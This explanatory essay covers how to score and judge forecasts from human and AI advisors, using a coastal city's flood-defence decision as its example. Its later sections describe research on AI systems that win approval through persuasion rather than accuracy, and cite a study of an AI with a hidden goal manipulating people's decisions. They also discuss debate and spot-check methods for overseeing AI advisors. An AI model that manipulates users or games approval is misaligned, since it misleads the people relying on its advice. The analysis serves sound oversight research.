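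An outside interest can easily outweigh a share. The advisor who thinks the tide is 20% likely expects to earn only $40,000 more from recommending the wall, so a $500,000 contract to manage the buyout would make recommending the buyout more profitable. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the decision maker chooses an option they like less. Here, the city would have to know about the contract and pay the advisor $500,000 if it built the wall. It would be cheaper to bar the advisor from managing the buyout.

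### Using a second advisor

A principal with two advisors can sometimes get honest predictions without a lottery. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes an earlier result by Hudson in which the principal pays each advisor the difference between their score and the other's on the chosen option. An advisor would no longer gain by steering the city towards a predictable plan, because that would raise both scores. But the proof assumes that the advisors have the same beliefs, so it doesn't cover a dispute in which one says 80% and the other says 20%.

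The new paper deals with a different way of misleading a principal, by leaving out a distinction that matters. In its example, a firm choosing between its old software and a new version values the possible outcomes at 10, 9, 5 and 0 points.

| Outcome | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
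| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is slightly better, averaging 7.6 points against the new software's 7.45. But if an expert gives the correct total chance of failure without separating minor from major failures, and the firm assumes the two are equally likely, the new software appears better, with 7.8 points against 7.1.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can generally make a single expert give the simplest description that includes everything relevant to the decision. They solve this by letting a second expert divide the outcomes further. If the extra detail changes the principal's choice, the second expert earns a reward at the first expert's expense. The first expert then does best to simplify only where no further detail would change the decision. The city could apply this informally by paying a second advisor to look for a distinction that would reverse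 the first advisor's recommendation, such as the one between flooded streets and lost lives.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Even a forecast about the chosen plan can be hard to score if the forecast affects the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect outcomes, as McCarthy explicitly did in 1956. That assumption holds for the height of the storm tide, which the city can't change, but not for the damage.

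Suppose the advisor has to forecast the probability that any of the low-lying homes will flood by 2041. If the forecast is above one third, the city will buy and demolish the homes, and the chance of a flooded home will be zero. Otherwise the city will build the wall, and the chance will be 80%. The city pays the advisor by the usual Brier formula.

| Report | City's action | Actual chance of flooded homes | Expected payment |
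|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Buys the homes | 0% | $36,000 |
| 34% | Buys the homes | 0% | $88,440 |
| 33% | Builds the wall | 80% | $61,910 |

An advisor who says 80% saves the homes but is paid badly and will look like an alarmist in 2041. The advisor would be paid most for reporting 34%, which is just high enough to make the city act. No honest report is possible, because any forecast above one third makes the chance zero, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80%.

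In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat a forecast as honest if it matches what the expert believes will happen once the forecast is public. They call such a forecast a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists whenever small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome's probability, but the city's threshold breaks this condition.

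Proper scoring rules can reward exaggeration even when an honest forecast exists. Suppose a forecast that the neighbourhood's shops will close frightens away customers, so the true chance of closure is 30% plus half the reported probability. A forecast of 60% is then exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. But a forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 80% and gets the best possible expected score, 0.20 (lower is better).

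There may also be several honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, any of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove correct if published. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally, and both above 60%, so it gives the AI no reason to choose 10%, the forecast most likely to keep the bank open.

They prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best expected score. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. The cases were simple and randomly generated, so the results show that the errors can be substantial but not how large they would be in practice.

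If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can make the errors as small as the principal likes. But the rule has to pay far more for accuracy at some probabilities than at others, perhaps millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

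A market of many small traders does better in theory, because no single trader has much influence over the outcome. The city's simplest option is to pay for a forecast of the tide's height, which no policy can change, and to ask separately what damage a given height would do under each plan.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In 2041, residents will probably judge the decision by its result, even with all the original forecasts in front of them. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this tendency by describing the same decision with different endings. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

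Twenty students rated the thinking behind 15 such medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the doctor's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students knew the odds the doctor had faced, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the outcome. When asked whether outcomes should count, seven of the eight students who answered said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

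In another experiment, participants rated decisions about simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated gambling at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won, so the outcome of the rejected option also affected their judgement. If the city buys the homes and no storm tide comes, residents will know that the wall would have been enough and may blame the council for a reasonable decision.

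*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect is large but comes from a single scenario. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study.

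Most of the new participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 people leaned towards saying they shouldn't, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). A council therefore can't assume that the public will accept "it was a good decision at the time" as a defence.

The public is sometimes right to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew. Recording more of what the city knows now will reduce people's need to rely on the result later.

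### What to write down before acting

A fair review in 2041 would need at least the following records:

| Record now | Use in 2041 |
|---|---|
| Every plan considered, with its expected cost and damage | Shows whether the advisor's plan was the best one available |
| Each expert's probability for the storm tide, and their reasons | Separates the forecast from the recommendation |
| Expected damage under each plan at several tide heights | Tests the damage forecast for the chosen plan, and shows what the advisor expected from the other |
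| The wall's design, the flood model and a map of the homes | Allows engineers to estimate what the wall would have done |
| The advisor's financial interests | Shows whether the advisor had a reason to favour one plan |
| The council's decision rule, and any part of the advice it rejected | Avoids blaming the advisor for a plan the city changed |

The wall's design and the flood model matter most for judging the path not taken. Because neither plan changes the sea, engineers could run the model with the tides recorded between 2027 and 2041 to estimate the damage that would have occurred if the city had built the wall. They could check the model against a similar town that did build one. The estimate would miss effects such as new homes built because people trusted the wall, but it would be much better than a guess made after the event.

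The city should also ask reviewers to rate the decision from the original file before they learn whether the tide came. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people showed less outcome bias when their attention was drawn to decision-makers' intentions before they made their judgments. Reviewers who live in the city will already know the outcome, so the city would do better to use people from elsewhere and remove its name from the file.

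## Test records and arguments of AI advisors

The city's advisor could be an AI system, and most of the methods described so far would apply to it unchanged. The main difference is that the city could test an AI much more extensively first, because it can answer thousands of questions in a day. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* puts the cost of one hobbyist's system at 5 to 15 cents a forecast, so a thousand forecasts would cost $150 at most. The city could also remove one piece of evidence and ask the AI again, which doesn't work with a human expert who remembers the evidence.

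Developers replace their models within months, so a model with an impressive record may no longer be in use. Copies of a model also share its mistakes, so consulting a thousand of them may be little more informative than consulting one.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems, or "bots", answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie.

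On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The last column below shows each season's average gap as a single forecast.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability where professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
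| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared questions. The city would still have to choose carefully, because a team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

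People and bots compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In late August, before the summer contest had ended, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville, who works with the company behind the AI that came third in spring. Fifty questions are too few to rank strong forecasters reliably, so these results are better evidence that AI systems are now among the best forecasters than that they outperform the best people.

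Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

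Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants can see the current price or crowd forecast. *The copier line* calculates what someone would score by copying that figure. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, copying would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries tested did significantly worse than the market price.

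ForecastBench also runs its own simple AI forecasters with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price. More sophisticated systems do their own research and may depend less on the price. But the city has no reliable market price for a storm tide in 2041, so it should ask how well its AI can forecast without seeing anyone else's estimate.

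All of these results are for short-term forecasts. Metaculus's spring questions opened from January to mid-April and settled by the end of May, and ForecastBench ranks a new system 50 days after it enters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that short-term questions limit what can be concluded from the Metaculus contests. This limit matters a great deal to a city that needs advice about an outcome fifteen years away.

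### Replaced models and shared mistakes

In the spring contest, outside developers could switch their bots to a newer model or rewrite the bots' instructions mid-season, so one bot's score could combine the results of several systems. The reasoning setting also mattered. Among Metaculus's own test bots, which it kept unchanged, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 on average with extended reasoning and 4.6 with its standard setting.

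The newest model isn't always the best forecaster. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored 8.6, below its predecessor and about level with the much older o3, although luck could explain those gaps. The city should therefore record the exact model, settings, instructions and search tools behind any forecast, and ask for the track record of that combination.

If the developer replaces its model every six months, the city will use about thirty versions before the end of 2041. Before each change, it could give the old and new versions the same few hundred questions about the coming months. It should also find out why the storm-tide forecast changes. If the forecast falls from 80% to 50% when a new model arrives, but the old model still gives 75% given the latest evidence, most of the fall came from the change of model. With a downloadable model, the city could keep an unchanged copy and repeat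 this test for years.

Shared mistakes are harder to see. If the errors of 100 copies of an AI advisor have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their forecasts is about as precise as the average of two independent forecasts. At 0.9, it is barely more precise than a single forecast. Metaculus found that adding bots to a team stopped helping once the team had about ten, partly because the bots added later were weaker.

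In a small example of how copies of a model behave, Bosse and colleagues used three agents, all running Gemini 3 Pro, to decide how 1,499 forecasting questions had turned out. Two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with a third, differently instructed agent on 100 or more. Changing the instructions made the second opinion more independent, but all three agents still shared the model's tendencies, such as relying on search summaries without checking the source.

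The city should therefore ask whether its reviewer and the other experts rely on the same model as its advisor. The same mistake could also affect every coastal city that consults that model.

### Testing an AI on the past

A backtest can score long-range forecasts without the long wait, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a score is hard to trust. In a backtest, the city could give an AI only the information available in 2011, ask for the chance of a record tide at each of 100 harbours by 2026, and score the answers the same day.

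The first problem is that knowing a question has already been resolved can reveal its answer. If a time traveller from 2035 knows whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure that it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

Long-range questions are especially likely to skew a test of an AI's forecasts. Suppose someone builds a test in 2026 from old questions about whether various harbours would flood by 2041. Only the questions about harbours that have already flooded have settled answers, so an AI could get a perfect score by always answering yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answer a tester could already confirm, whatever it turned out to be.

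Later information can also leak through the search engine. Websites update old pages without changing the date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to the first nine months of 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won in October. Search engines also rank old pages using later data. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently displayed results about the city's virology institute, which became world famous only during the Covid pandemic.

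Historical data may have changed too. Enron restated its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A tide record that engineers later corrected would likewise give the AI better data than anyone had at the time.

A model tested on past events may have seen their outcomes in its training data. Developers publish training cutoff dates as guidance for users but don't guarantee them. One version of GPT-4o output October 2023 as its cutoff. When the researchers changed the cutoff to November in the prompt, the model produced the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that this might have been a guess based on earlier reports.

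The safest rule is to test a model only on events that happened after its release. But this limits how far ahead the test can look to the model's age, and most models are out of date within a year. A backtest of the city's actual advisor therefore cannot cover long-range advice without using events that may be in its training data.

### Questions written with hindsight and scores that mislead

Testers often write questions from news stories after the event, so the questions can hint at the answers. One such set includes a question about whether police will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand unless they had reason to expect it. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions.

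News also leaves out much of what didn't happen. A company that closes early in the year gets little coverage by autumn, so someone writing questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its autumn revenue, even though that would have been a reasonable question for a forecaster a year earlier.

Even a clean test may favour the wrong system. Suppose 100 questions all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins an election. An honest AI answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). An AI that assumes one candidate will win scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so it beats the honest AI half the time, although its expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad. If developers enter many systems with different assumptions, one that assumed the right winner will probably come first.

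A backtest on one stormy decade would favour alarmist systems in the same way, even if it covered 100 harbours. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods, so that one event can't determine the whole result.

An average score may also be a poor measure of how well an advisor predicts the rare events that worry a principal most. For example, half the questions on a test might have a base rate of 50% and the other half a base rate of 5%.

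| Forecaster | Brier score on 50% questions | Brier score on 5% questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Knows every rare event in advance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Is moderately good at the 50% questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The last forecaster has the best average score but can't predict rare events at all, so a city that wants advice about extreme tides should ask for separate scores on rare events. It should also check which subjects the test questions cover, since about half of the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined came from a single database of armed conflicts.

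### How far ahead backtests have reached

Researchers can make a longer test fair by training a model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with successive yearly cut-offs, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments). Each model predicted text less accurately when the text dated from after its cut-off, which suggests that little later information had leaked into its training. In tests on financial news, models trained on later text appeared to predict better than those that weren't.

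The evidence on the size of this advantage is mixed. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) cites one study that found a gain from later text and another that found no consistent improvement.

Training data that reveals the outcomes could be a larger problem at longer horizons. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-2 found signals about share returns in news more than three years old. Those signals may have come from the old news itself, or from later text in the training data that described what happened to the companies. The study also tested a model trained on no text from the test period. Its daily forecasts had a rank correlation of 1.90% with the outcomes, compared with 2.67% for Llama-2, but the gap could be because the model was weaker as well as better isolated from later text.

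Every part of the system needs the same cut-off date. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that an old model can still benefit from hindsight if the software that selects what it reads was trained on later text.

The longest attempt so far goes back almost a century. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a language model trained only on text from before 1931 and measure how surprising short descriptions of later events are to it. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. When the model was asked about the future, its answers described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930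 thinks*.

A model's measured surprise may come from an unfamiliar name or phrase as well as from the event, so it is not the same as a forecast. There seems to be no published backtest that scores an AI's stated probabilities at horizons of five years or more.

Someone could build a fifteen-year test record by training a model on text up to 2011 and asking it about 2026. Cost would be a serious obstacle. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* notes that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The model would also have less text to learn from. A small model trained for the test might show that AI can forecast tides over fifteen years, but its score wouldn't measure the accuracy of the much larger model advising the city.

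### Writing new questions and training on the answers

The alternative is to ask about the real future and wait a few months. Until recently, writing enough good questions took a lot of human work. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents rejected all but 1,499 as vague, trivial, repetitive or hard to settle. The agents wrote the questions around the start of October 2025 about events due by the end of December, so hindsight could not affect them.

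An expert checked a random sample of 100 answers. Two were wrong, and two more were for questions that the system should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. But outside forecasters rejected about a quarter of a sample of 149 questions, mostly for being trivial or uninteresting.

Stronger models scored better on the questions than weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. A city could use this method to test an AI on hundreds of new questions about its own coast every few months.

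Developers can also use settled questions to train an AI to forecast, but small errors in the answers then matter more. Suppose the system that settles the questions gets 2% of them wrong. For a disaster with a true chance of 1%, the recorded answer will be "yes" about 3% of the time, so an AI trained on those answers scores best by reporting 3%, three times the true chance.

Training an AI on outcomes may also teach it mainly short-range forecasting. If the AI learns who won an election before it forecasts the earlier primaries, the election result helps reveal the answer. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but each event then comes soon after the last one the AI learned about, so the AI practises only short-range forecasting.

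An AI advisor that forecasts better over short horizons may not forecast better over long ones. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that a model trained for the task scored 56.4 on short horizons, against 48.9 for the general-purpose model GLM-5.3. On long horizons, the trained model scored 52.3 and GLM-5.3 scored 57.4. The models also differ in other ways, so these scores don't prove that the training caused the difference.

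### What a layperson can judge in an AI's advice

The city has no long-range record to rely on, so it has to consider the advice itself. Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and his question applies here with few changes. Three of his five kinds of evidence have limits here. Track records cover only short horizons and may belong to an earlier model. Agreement among AI systems may come from shared training. Leaderboards take the place of credentials, but they rest on the same short-range questions as the track records.

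The interests behind an AI's advice are harder to detect than those behind a human's. An AI earns no fee, but its developer does, and whoever deploys it can give it instructions that the city never sees. The city can ask who built, paid for and instructed the system, but it can't learn much by asking the AI whether it is impartial.

Goldman accepted that a novice can't check an expert's technical premises, but thought a novice might notice when one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply. He regarded this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warned that quick, smooth answers might reflect only a practised style. The warning is much more important for language models, which can fluently defend almost any position.

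The city can test how much weight the argument deserves by asking the same AI to make the best case for the sea wall. If the council finds that case just as convincing as the one for the buyout, then hearing a convincing case has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change the city's estimate.

### People judging one AI or two

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, hoping that the truth would be easier to defend than a falsehood. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI. In several experiments in 2023 and 2024, judges answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy when the single advisor had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

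That comparison makes the single advisor unusually unreliable. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people know that an AI is usually right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. GPT-3.5's initial answer was right for exactly three of the four questions.

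Talking with the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time. They correctly rejected its initial answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong, and in 20 of those 72 the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them.

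These figures imply that people ended up agreeing with the AI's initial answer about 82% of the time when it was right and 62% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If the city's council were no better at judging its advisor, being persuaded should raise its estimated probability of the storm tide from 20% to about 25%, which is too low to justify the buyout.

Half of the participants first read arguments by the AI for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Their Brier scores were slightly worse. Reading both sides seems to make people less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong, but it may also make them doubt it when it is right.

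In a second experiment, participants checked the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who look for support for a claim can usually find some, and a council member searching for evidence of rising seas would easily find it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with an AI had beaten both the AI alone and people working alone. On factual questions, people who questioned the AI for longer did worse. Those working with the AI may have succeeded mainly by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That strategy stops working once the AI knows more than the judge about the whole subject.

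### Why approval can reward persuasion

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. This should encourage accuracy if people approve of true answers more often than false ones, but it also rewards anything else that wins approval.

The figures from Recchia and colleagues' first experiment show how strong the second incentive could be. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and earns one point whenever a person accepts its answer. People accept 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, so it averages 0.77 points. It can improve in two ways:

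| Change | Average reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | |
| Becomes right 80% of the time | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Makes its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The second improvement earns about five times as much approval as the first but makes the AI no more accurate. Training strengthens whatever earned approval, so the AI can learn the second improvement without intending to deceive anyone.

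Several experiments have found that AI can persuade people without informing them. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with a more capable AI advisor. Because that advisor had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found that an AI with a hidden goal achieved it in 65.4% of people's decisions, or 30.4% when a second AI warned them about manipulation.

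In another study from 2024, researchers trained an AI to write solutions that a weaker model could verify, and people working under time pressure also found those solutions easier to check. The result depends on what the developer rewards, so the city should ask whether its advisor learned from people's approval, settled outcomes or both.

### Checks that a false claim would probably fail

The city can check randomly chosen parts of the AI's argument instead of deciding whether the whole argument is convincing. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out the conditions under which such checks limit the chance of accepting a false claim, however clever or dishonest the AI is. The person checking accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after the first failure.

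For example, the AI gives the city a list of 2,000 homes and says that all of them lie below the planned wall's height. If 5% of the entries are wrong, a random check has a 5% chance of finding an error. The chance of finding no errors in 59 checks is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Better writing can't help the AI avoid detection, because the city chooses which homes to check only after receiving the list.

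Whether 59 checks are enough depends on which errors matter. If only one home on the list is wrong, they will miss it about 97% of the time. Surveyors also make mistakes. If a surveyor wrongly fails 1% of correct entries, a completely accurate list has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 checks. Each extra check makes the city less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

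Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with people. In simulations where one AI checked another's answers, those that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

The method also works only for claims that are definitely true or false and that someone can check with a known error rate. The city could use it on the homes' heights, the tide data and the calculations in the flood model, but not on the claim that a storm tide is 80% likely by 2041. An advisor could pass every available check and still be wrong about how fast an ice sheet will melt.

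Nearly all experiments on judging AI arguments are limited to questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to count the judges' mistakes. Known answers may also make the judges' task easier, since a false claim about contract law conflicts with something a lawyer could look up, while a mistaken forecast for 2041 needn't conflict with any known fact.

The city can at least measure how good its own panel of judges is. It could collect old disputes about floods, dams and coastal defences that have since been settled, remove the names and dates, and have an AI argue for the right side in some and the wrong side in others. If the panel accepted 80% of the right arguments and 40% of the wrong ones, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 2. That would raise a starting probability of 20% to one third, where the buyout breaks even, provided the panel judges open questions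 as well as it judges settled ones.
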